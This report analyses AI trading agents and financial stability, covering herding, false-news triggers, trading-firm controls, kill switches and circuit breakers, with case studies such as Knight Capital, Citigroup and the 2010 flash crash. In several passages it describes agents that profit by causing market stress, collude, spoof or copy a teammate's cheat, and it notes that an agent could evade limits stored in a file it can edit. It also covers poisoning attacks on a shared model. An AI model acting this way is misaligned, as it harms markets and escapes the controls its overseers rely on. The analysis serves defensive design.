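Central bank officials have repeatedly warned about herding, and central banks are now building a simulated market to study it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched the effort, called Project Logos, on 4 June 2026. The BIS Innovation Hub's centres in London and the euro area are working on it with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank.

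BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare, under controlled conditions, how the two kinds interpret information, divide their money between assets and respond to constraints over time. Rule-based managers can also sell together, so the comparison is needed to tell whether language models herd more than the programs they replace.

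BIS wants to find out what makes agents' decisions correlated, whether stress and uncertainty strengthen the correlation, and which interventions change it. It plans to produce a working prototype and a report. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has given no results. Its published plans cover how agents choose portfolio assets and do not mention repo or margin calls, so the first results may reveal more about agents forming similar views than about forced selling.

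### False news as a common trigger

On 7 April 2025, days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, a false headline spread that the White House was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. CNBC broadcast it and Reuters repeated it. American share prices jumped by several per cent within minutes, then fell back when the White House called the report fake news. AI agents controlled very little money at the time, so they probably contributed little to these price swings.

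An agent would have had difficulty recognising the headline as false. Reuters had taken it from CNBC, so checking a second outlet would have seemed to confirm it. The claim was also plausible, since Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries two days later, on 9 April. An agent that waited for an official statement would have avoided the false report, but it would have bought later than agents that did not wait when the real pause was announced. Competition for profit therefore favours agents that react before they can check.

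Ross and colleagues tested the effect of shared false information by giving each agent in their simulated market eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. When only language-model agents traded, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test was severe because the comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and told agents to trade on the lower estimate. Real agents would usually see some disagreement.

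Someone could plant such information deliberately. In the earlier example of an agent that profits from market stress, a derivative gained £500,000 for each basis point that gilt yields rose, but the agent spent £2 million pushing them up. If a false report made other people's agents sell enough to raise yields by 4 basis points, the derivative would gain £2 million with almost none of that spending. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a mathematical study by Federal Reserve staff, makes a related point about attacks on a shared model. Each additional user makes the model a more attractive target when the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents using it and the cost of the attack does not.

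The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* (2026) argues that hostile states could use this weakness. The American think tank imagines AI agents that corrupt the data other trading systems rely on, spread rumours to start bank runs, and time ransomware attacks to coincide with bets against regional banks. It also says that several Western financial institutions detected unusual trading in March 2025 that suggested such data poisoning. But it names no institution, market or loss and says the details "remain confidential", so outsiders cannot check whether an attack took place. The tariff headline is better evidence that false information can move a market, although nobody has shown it was an attack.

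### Would a mix of models help?

The obvious remedy is to run agents on different models. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends this within a single investment firm, because 21 agents that use different methods but share one language model could amount to "a single hidden bet". It also suggests combining the agents with conventional programs whose calculations do not depend on a language model. Gong makes "diversity by design" a principle for the whole financial system, and Nagaraj and Lee want limits on shared dependence to be set before anything goes wrong.

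How much this would achieve depends on how differently the models behave. Suppose the orders of two agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.6, and those of two agents on different models a correlation of 0.4. If a large number of agents split evenly between five models, the average correlation is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

The typical imbalance in their orders is then 14% smaller than if they all used one model. Adding more models could bring the total reduction to at most 18%, because the correlation of 0.4 would remain. Even these figures may be optimistic, since Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies agreed about as much as models from the same company.

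Kohli's simulation produced a similar result. The worst market-wide falls were almost unchanged (0.2% larger) when clients were spread across more providers. Three changes to the automatic rules together reduced these falls by 63%: giving agents different risk limits, spreading their sales over several days, and pausing their trading when too many were selling. The changes had no measurable cost for clients.

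A mix of providers still limits the damage if one provider releases a faulty update or an attacker takes control of its model, because only the agents that use that provider are affected. Kohli estimates that today's concentration makes the damage from a compromised provider about 5.7 times as large as it would be in a diversified market.

Firms have little reason to use different models or sell more slowly on their own. A firm that chooses a weaker model for the sake of variety bears the whole cost and gets little of the benefit. A fund that spreads its sales over a week while others sell at once gets the worst prices. Supervisors could require both changes, but a single risk limit for all firms would recreate the problem because their agents would all reach it at the same time.

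## Order limits and kill switches inside trading firms

An AI agent's order passes through the systems of a bank, fund or broker before it reaches a market, and those systems can block it. Regulators require firms to check orders because faulty programs and typing errors can send very large unintended orders. The failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 involved share trading without AI agents, but a firm that let an agent trade government bonds would rely on the same controls.

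### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code in the router for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that started on 1 August. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out what went wrong.

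The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

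When trading opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. The prices of 37 of the 154 affected stocks moved by more than 10%, and Knight accounted for over half of the trading in those 37.

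Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router, which kept trading. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits. Technicians then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

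Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it lost on the trades. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader checked a field that should have shown this total, but a data feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces how much of the order got through each stage.

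| Stage | Value of the order |
|---|---|
| As entered | $444 billion |
| After blocks that the trader could not override | $196 billion |
| After checks on entry to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Not suspended during trading | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

At 08:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks, and the trader overrode all of these with one click. Another box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The algorithm spread the sale over the day, which is the main reason so little of it reached the market in the first 15 minutes.

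An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The desk monitoring Citigroup's algorithms rang colleagues and read newswires to find out why, but did not act on 284 alerts about the bank's own orders. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10. Another monitoring team sent an e-mail about it at 09:31. Citigroup lost $48 million.

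A block on the total value of a basket of shares would have stopped the order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in the turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the incident.

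The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. It also found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but had never tested an order's path through all of them.

Citigroup then gave London the same $4 billion limit on baskets that New York had. This limit would stop another $444 billion order, but it is almost three times what Citigroup sold that morning and 69 times the intended trade, so an order ten times too large would still pass. The bank therefore also cut its limit for each share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%.

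### How the controls work

Say a bank allows an agent to trade gilts in orders of up to £50 million, at prices within 1% of the market, and to hold no more than £500 million. Before an order leaves the bank, a program compares it with these limits and rejects it if it breaks one. The position check has to include orders that have not yet traded:

current holding + unfilled buy orders + new order ≤ limit

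If the agent holds £430 million and has £40 million of unfilled purchases, the check rejects a new purchase of £50 million. A check on holdings alone would allow it, and the agent could end up with £520 million. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits that did not count unfilled orders.

Price limits are the hardest limits to set for a crisis. On 27 September 2022, thirty-year gilt yields rose by 67 basis points between morning and evening, cutting the gilts' price by roughly a tenth. Citigroup's 5% control would have suspended a sale of these gilts begun that morning, even if the seller needed the money for a margin call. A firm that widens the limit to allow such trades has to remember to narrow it afterwards.

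Message limits cap how many orders, changes and cancellations a program can send in a given time. A large broker normally sends so many messages that a single firm-wide limit may catch few malfunctions. A limit on repeated trades for the same customer order would have stopped Power Peg almost immediately.

Firms also test programs before release, first in simulated markets and then with small live trades. Once a program is trading, staff watch its orders, positions and losses. If something goes wrong, they can use a kill switch, which cancels the program's unfilled orders and stops it from sending more. A kill switch affects the orders of a single firm or program, whereas a trading halt stops a whole market.

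### What the rules require

The 2010 American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, and its chief executive signed a certificate five months before the failure.

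Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets, requires firms that use algorithms to have resilient systems, suitable trading limits, and proper testing and monitoring. RTS 6, a technical standard that adds detail to these rules, requires limits on price, order value, order volume and messages, and a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unfilled orders on every trading venue. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds. Before a firm can send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it.

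*FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, a summary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, explains that Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU and has related rules in the FCA's handbook. The PRA's rulebook has its own section on algorithmic trading. The citations in the two Citigroup notices show that these rules apply even when the problem starts with a person's typing error. The rules also define algorithmic trading broadly enough to include an AI agent at an investment firm that decides the timing, price or size of orders with little human involvement.

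In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls for checking orders before they left the firm, but testing was weaker. Some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions, and some tested mainly whether a program worked and left misconduct to checks after trading. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not understand well how the supplier had built them. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required two firms to commit formally to improving.

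A firm using an AI agent will usually be in the same situation as those buyers, because few trading firms build their own language models. The supplier can test the model's general behaviour but does not know the firm's positions, clients or limits.

### What changes when an AI agent trades

According to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a note by the law firm Debevoise, American regulators have said that firms' duties stay the same when they use generative AI. This makes sense for order limits. A program that rejects orders above £50 million works equally well against a typing error, a software fault and an agent trying to cause a crash, because the check doesn't depend on why the order was sent.

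In the earlier example, an agent that profits from market stress sells £1 billion of gilts. An order limit of £50 million would only make the agent split the sale into twenty pieces, but a £500 million limit on its total position could stop it halfway. Other harmful strategies stay well within such limits. A spoofer cancels most of its orders and may end the day holding nothing. Colluding traders buy less than they would if they competed, so a maximum order size does not constrain them. Detecting these strategies requires surveillance of patterns across many orders.

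An agent can also trade through several brokers. If three brokers each allow a fund a £500 million position, the fund's agent can build a £1.5 billion position while each broker sees only the £500 million it allows. A bank can avoid this internally by sending all its agents' orders through one gateway and limiting the total. Retail customers' accounts have no such gateway. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) notes that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents. An agent connected to all of them would have access to the customer's total position, but each broker would see only its own part.

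Testing also becomes less reliable. RTS 6 requires firms to test material changes to an algorithm, and the FCA found that some firms had not clearly documented which changes count as material. A new model version, a reworded instruction or access to another tool could each change how a language-model agent trades. A firm can keep using one version of a model and repeat its tests before switching. But an agent's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same, as it did when Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheat. Such a change could happen months after a successful test.

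Knight's failure was a simpler version of this problem. Power Peg had worked when Knight last used it, but a later change to another part of the program made it dangerous.

### Permissions, approval and separate limits

A firm can prevent some misuse by restricting what an agent can trade. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* shows that the broker initially let outside agents place only "long" orders, so they could buy shares and later sell them but could not bet on a fall. A bond fund could similarly limit its agent to gilts the fund can pay for, without futures or repo. The agent would then find it very hard to profit from a crash, but it also could not use futures to protect the fund against one.

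According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can place trades in only one account but can see the positions and order history in all of the customer's accounts. At a bank, similar access could show an agent which clients were about to sell. A narrower design would give the agent only the data it needs for its own trades.

Human approval is practical only for a small share of orders. Roberts reports that customers had opened more than 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood by late September and that agents were transacting there nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 transactions a day per account, although the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades. A firm could require approval only above a threshold, such as £10 million. It should apply the threshold to the agent's total trading over a day, or the agent could avoid it by sending eleven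 orders of £9 million.

Citigroup's failure shows that approval can be a weak safeguard. The list of 711 warnings was badly designed, but the final box showed a single total more than 3,000 times too high, and the trader still approved it. Someone who had not written the order might have been more careful, but only if they had few enough requests to read each one properly. Firms should therefore use approval for orders that are unusual but possibly justified. They should block orders that could never be justified, and nobody on the trading desk should be able to override the block.

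The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. Many firms in the FCA's review ran their checks on an internal server, so an order that failed could not leave the firm. A language-model agent that can write and run code needs this separation even more than a conventional algorithm. The agent could get around its limits while trying to complete its task if they are in a file it can edit, or if it has the password for a direct connection to the exchange. A safer design keeps the password on the gateway and lets only risk managers raise a limit.

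It is unclear how much of this American regulators expect from retail brokers. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended position limits, order-size limits or approval procedures for agents. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports that their letter also asked whether existing law was sufficient, and that eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee backed it. On 24 November, Britain's FCA published its expectations for both financial firms and technology companies in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that companies whose agents make investment decisions for consumers could fall under financial regulation.

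### What a kill switch leaves behind

When Robinhood launched agent trading, it said customers could instantly disable their agents. Its risk disclosure warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Both can be true, because a customer has to notice a problem before disabling the agent, and disabling it does not undo its trades.

How quickly a firm disconnects a faulty system still matters. If Knight's unwanted position grew at a steady pace, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have left the firm with about $740 million of shares bought and sold by mistake instead of $6.65 billion. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it first.

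But stopping an agent halfway through a trade can create a new risk. Suppose an agent buys £1 billion of the ten-year bond described at the start and plans to sell futures against it, so that a general change in yields will cost the firm little. If the kill switch stops the agent after it buys the bonds but before it sells the futures, the firm loses £810,000 for every basis point that yields rise. A rise of 20 basis points before staff can sell the futures would cost £16.2 million.

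The PRA describes a small accident of this kind at Citigroup in 2018. The bank was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares in a closing auction, so its position would not change. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it and resubmitted 2 million shares' worth, but did not notice the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked correctly on each order, but Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the two.

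A firm could instead let a stopped agent, or a simpler program that takes over from it, send only orders that reduce risk. The firm would then have to measure the risk of the whole position. Selling the £1 billion of bonds would reduce risk if the agent had not yet sold the futures, but if it had, the sale would leave the firm exposed to a fall in yields. A switch that automatically closes the whole position would avoid that mistake, but it would do so at any price. If many firms' agents reached their loss limits on the same bad day for gilts, their switches would add to the forced selling.

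For a large bond position, it is usually safer to stop the agent and have a trader reduce the risk through a separate system. That requires someone who knows the position and is at work when the switch trips. At 08:48 on 2 May 2022, eight minutes before a Citigroup trader sent a $444 billion order, the bank's usual monitoring desk handed over to stand-ins because staff were on leave.

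## Trading halts in shares, futures and government bonds

A circuit breaker pauses trading or limits prices for everyone in a market after a large or fast price move, whereas a kill switch stops only one firm's trading. American share markets adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and most futures exchanges also have them. But much government bond trading takes place outside exchanges, so no exchange can halt it.

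Official investigators have studied two sudden price swings in detail, one in American shares in 2010 and one in Treasuries in 2014. Both involved heavy algorithmic trading but no AI agents.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with share prices already falling on worries about Greek debt, an investment manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The manager's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, while a similar sale earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

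The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, explained the speed in their findings of 30 September 2010, included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The manager's algorithm responded to the high volume by selling more, although there were few real buyers. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the remaining bids totalled about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

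At 2:45:28 the exchange's "stop logic" paused the E-mini for five seconds. Under this control, the exchange stops matching orders when stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, are about to push the price outside a permitted range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM) explains, and it began just as the contract hit its low for the day. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the manager's algorithm kept selling for several more minutes. The gap between bids and offers quickly returned to normal, according to CFTC staff figures reported by FIA, a futures trade association.

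Shares had no such pause and kept falling. Many market makers' systems had stopped quoting because prices looked wrong, which left some shares with only "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, credited its pause with the recovery and called for an end to stub quotes. In testimony, it pointed out that the E-mini and the share market had fallen almost in step until the pause, when only the E-mini stopped falling. This is good evidence that the pause helped, though it comes from the company that runs the pause. The comparison also can't show whether some sellers moved to shares because trading in the E-mini had stopped.

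Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later found, in *The Flash Crash*, that the most active high-frequency traders traded the same way during the fall as before it, so a change in their behaviour did not start it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, with spoofing the E-mini on the day of the crash. The official 2010 findings had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed to it.

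### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

On 15 October 2014 the price of Treasuries shot up and came back down. At 8:30 a.m. the American government published slightly weak retail sales figures. A surprise of that size would normally lower the ten-year yield by about 2 basis points, but the yield fell by 11 in 25 minutes. An hour later, with no news, it dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes. Five minutes after that it was back at 1.99%, and it ended the day only 6 basis points below the previous close. Since 1998 the yield had moved further within a day only three times, each time after a major policy announcement.

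Five American authorities examined the records of individual traders and reported their findings nine months later in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). Firms that trade their own money, almost entirely by algorithm, accounted for 74% of ten-year bond trading on the main electronic platform while the price was rising. They kept the gap between their bids and offers narrow but offered to trade much smaller amounts. Banks widened theirs and, for brief periods, offered almost no bonds for sale. The amount available to trade was about a fifth of its average for that time of day.

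Some of the trading firms' algorithms sold as the price rose, which probably helped to keep trading continuous. Others bought aggressively and added to positions they already held. Their trades largely offset each other, so the firms' combined holdings hardly changed. A supervisor watching only the combined holdings would have missed the buying that pushed the price up.

| | E-mini, 6 May 2010 | Ten-year Treasury, 15 October 2014 |
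|---|---|---|
| Fast move | Price down more than 5% in 4.5 minutes | Yield down 16 basis points in 6 minutes (price up about 1.4%) |
| Amount available to trade | Less than 1% of the morning's bids | About 20% of the average |
| Pause | 5 seconds | None |
| Cancelled trades | More than 20,000 in shares | None on the platforms studied |
| Main cause found | A large automated sale | None |

The investigators found no typing error and no very large order behind the 2014 move. They noticed that the price turned when some large sell orders became visible. Futures traders see only the orders at the ten best prices on each side, and the rising price had brought these orders, placed earlier, within that range. Most of the orders never traded. The investigators also found firms trading with themselves, perhaps because one of a firm's algorithms had traded with another. Such trades made up 15% of trading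 in ten-year notes on the platform during the rise, but nobody could say whether they contributed to it.

The price recovered in 2014 without a trading pause, so the 2010 pause may not have been the only cause of the E-mini's rebound.

### How circuit breakers work

American regulators approved price bands for individual shares after the flash crash. For most large companies the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges do not allow trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

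A separate rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones. The index was down about 9% at its worst, so the rule was not triggered. CME Group applies the same three percentages to share futures during the day. In a 2012 filing, it aligned its halts with those in the share market.

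Futures exchanges also have controls that follow the price through the day. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a dynamic circuit breaker, which limits how far a price can move within a set period, usually an hour. Another control, velocity logic, detects large moves over extremely short periods. The response to a price reaching its limit varies by product. Some markets halt until the exchange can widen the limit, according to a newer version of the guide.

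Treasury futures got special price limits in December 2014, two months after the unexplained swing. CME Group's *Amendments to CBOT Rule 589* (2020) announced that dynamic limits would apply to them from 26 July 2020. The CFTC has since required every American futures exchange to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading.

In the European Union, Article 48 of MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading after a significant price move over a short period, in the instrument itself or in a related market. Each exchange sets its own thresholds, but must consider how liquid the instrument is and who trades it. Many European exchanges respond to a sharp move by holding an auction, in which orders accumulate for a few minutes and then trade at a single price. An exchange that is important for an instrument must also tell its regulator when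 it halts trading, so that regulators can decide whether other venues should stop too.

Thresholds designed for shares would work badly for bonds. Under the duration rule, a 7% fall in price corresponds to a rise in yield of about 86 basis points for the ten-year bond described at the start, but only 40 basis points for the thirty-year bond. The 2014 swing would not have come close to a 7% limit. But on 27 September 2022, it would have stopped trading in thirty-year gilts while pension funds still had margin calls to meet.

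### Which bond trades a halt can stop

| Where the trade takes place | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|
| Bond futures on an exchange | Standard in America and Europe |
| Electronic order book for bonds | Required in the EU, at levels the platform sets; American platforms had none in 2015 |
| Platform where investors ask dealers for quotes | EU duty applies, but there is often no continuous price to measure |
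| Directly with a dealer | None, though the dealer can refuse to quote |

An order book is a list of firm bids and offers that a computer matches, as on MTS. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *The evolution of the U.S. Treasury CLOB* puts Treasury trading on order books at $195 billion a day in the first half of 2025. That is about a fifth of all Treasury trading, but it sets the benchmark price that everyone else uses. Pausing order-book trading would remove that price while leaving most of the market legally open.

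Britain kept rules similar to Article 48 after leaving the EU, so gilt futures have circuit breakers. But these don't apply when a pension fund sells a large block of gilts by phoning a dealer. To stop that trade, a regulator would have to forbid dealers from trading with their clients.

### Where the selling goes

Suppose trading in gilt futures pauses while a pension fund urgently needs cash. The fund phones a dealer and offers £100 million of thirty-year gilts. The dealer would normally hedge the purchase by selling futures at once. With futures halted, it has to carry the risk, and it loses about £173,000 for every basis point that yields rise. A dealer that feared a rise of 20 basis points before futures reopened would want a discount of about £3.5 million. The pause would then have moved the sale to a market where it lowers the price more.

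When futures trading halts, a bond dealer may prefer not to quote at all. In 2014 the prices of Treasuries and their futures followed each other within about five milliseconds, because automated traders linked the two markets. If a dealer's quoting program takes its prices from the futures market, it has no current prices to use when that market stops. Halting futures and electronic bond platforms together would prevent some selling from moving between them, but investors could still sell through dealers or sell another country's bonds.

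American shares had this problem on 24 August 2015. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC research note, describes how the E-mini hit its 5% overnight limit and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, kept trading and opened 5.2% down. Over the day, the price bands for individual securities caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders who usually keep a fund's price in line with the shares it owns could not count on trading both, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

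### The rush to sell before a halt

A halt can also cause selling before it begins. Take a hedge fund that holds £100 million of bonds with £2 million of its own money. It may be comfortable with this as long as it can sell within minutes if the price starts to fall. If it thinks trading might stop and the bonds reopen 4% lower, the most it can hold without risking insolvency is

£2 million / 0.04 = £50 million

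The leveraged fund has to sell half its bonds before trading halts. Its sales push the price towards the threshold for a halt, which puts other leveraged funds in the same position. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models a market in which optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. The optimists cannot cut their holdings during a halt if bad news arrives, so they sell shares beforehand to repay their debts. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and the price falls to what they will pay. In the model, a circuit breaker lowers the share price, makes it more volatile and makes it more likely to fall to the level that triggers a halt.

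In the model, a halt lasts until the end of the day, so the model probably exaggerates the effect of a five-minute pause. But hedge funds often borrow far more against government bonds than investors borrow against shares. At a leverage of 50, even a small expected fall during a halt would force large sales, so a magnet effect could be stronger in bonds.

From January 2016, China stopped share trading for 15 minutes if its main index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% and trading paused. Within minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7%, closing the market for the day. On Thursday the index hit both limits again, so quickly that investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour all day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

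Investors were already worried about China's currency and economy that week, so prices would probably have fallen anyway. But the thresholds were badly chosen. After a 5% fall, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next trading day. The American thresholds, by comparison, are six and seven percentage points apart.

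The American market-wide halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, the S&P 500 fell 7% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The fall did not reach 13% on any of those days. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market, and found no significant magnet effect. But the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and the episode was a weak test of the magnet effect because on three of the four days the index reached the threshold within about six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell before the halt. David Cho and colleagues (2003) did find that the prices of individual shares in Taiwan moved faster as they neared their daily limits, though more clearly for rises than for falls.

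The evidence supports short pauses when buyers exist but their orders have not arrived, as seems to have been the case in 2010. A pause helps much less when buyers are missing. Treasuries were hard to sell in March 2020 because so many investors wanted cash at once, and the market recovered only with the help of huge Federal Reserve purchases.

A halt's length would matter for AI agents too. Five seconds is enough for a fast algorithm, but a language model may need longer to read the news and reconsider. But during a longer pause, agents built on similar models might reach the same conclusion and all sell when trading resumes.

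### A stop for faulty AI models

In a June 2026 speech, Breeden suggested that simulations could be used to explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026) reported that this measure was under consideration, as did the headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). The speech was more tentative than these reports, and The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) noted that she proposed no specific rules.

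Such a stop could halt all traders when prices moved too far, which would make it an ordinary circuit breaker extended to more of the bond market. Or it could halt only AI agents, but someone would first have to establish that they were at fault.

That would be very hard to do in time. SEC and CFTC staff took almost five months to explain the flash crash. Five authorities with detailed trading records spent nine months studying the twelve-minute swing of 2014 and found no single cause. A price trigger would be quick, but it could also halt trading after a budget that frightens investors, which can move gilts as much as a faulty model can. Detecting that most agents were selling would not be enough either, because agents that all trade in the same direction can make prices more accurate, as they did in the simulation by Ross and colleagues.

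A fault would be easier to recognise if the model's developer found it, for instance after a bad update. The developer could then withdraw the model, which would stop every agent that depended on its servers. This would not stop agents at a bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The withdrawal would also leave many firms with half-finished trades at once.

### Who would give the order, and to whom

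The Bank of England could not give the order alone. The FCA supervises Britain's exchanges and trading platforms and can require them to suspend trading in a particular instrument, but an order to suspend one type of trader in every instrument would probably need new powers. Authority is also divided in the United States. The CFTC can direct futures exchanges in an emergency, but the SEC's power to suspend trading in a security does not cover Treasuries. A hedge fund's agent might hold gilts, Treasuries and futures on both, so if Britain stopped it from trading, it could sell Treasury futures in Chicago instead. Regulators could not negotiate a joint response in twelve minutes, so they would have to agree in advance on what would trigger it.

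Exchanges would then need to know which orders came from AI agents. Article 48 already requires members of EU exchanges to label orders generated by algorithms and to identify the algorithm, but the label does not distinguish a fixed rule from a language model. Robinhood's separate agent accounts would be easy to identify, but other cases are less clear. At Interactive Brokers, an agent drafts the order and a person approves it. At a bank, a language model might write a conventional trading program but have no part in the thousands of orders the program then sends. Firms would also have a reason to define "AI" narrowly if they expected orders labelled as AI to be stopped first.

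Even if labels identified every AI agent correctly, halting only those agents could reduce liquidity, because the same kind of trader may both push the price and supply the orders that slow it. While the Treasury price was climbing in 2014, automated trading firms supplied about 80% of the bids and offers at the best three prices on the main bond platform. Stopping all of them would have removed the aggressive buyers and most of the sellers they were buying from. If AI agents played a similar role in gilts, a halt aimed at them could cause the loss of liquidity it was meant to prevent.

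Limiting agents may therefore be safer than stopping them. The closest thing to a test is Kohli's simulation, where three changes together made the worst falls much smaller. One of them paused agents when too many were selling. But the simulation covered shares, and the combined result does not show how much the pause achieved alone.

### Hedging and debt auctions during a stop

A trading halt would also block agents' trades that reduce risk, such as selling futures to protect a pension fund or buying gilts to close a bet on lower prices. If an exchange exempted such trades, it would have to trust a firm's claim that a sale of futures offset bonds bought elsewhere, because an exchange sees only the trades made on it. Margin calls would continue during the halt, and without reliable prices a clearing house might ask for more cash as a precaution.

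Governments sell debt to dealers at auctions scheduled in advance, and dealers usually sell futures or other bonds to limit their risk until they can pass the new bonds on to investors. If a trading halt prevented this hedging, dealers would bid lower prices. Suppose the government is selling £4 billion of ten-year gilts and dealers want an extra 5 basis points of yield because they cannot hedge. The government would pay another £2 million a year for ten years, even if the market recovered that afternoon. It could postpone the sale, but investors already worried about the public finances might take that as a bad sign. Exempting the auction from the halt would help little unless the exemption also covered the dealers' hedges.

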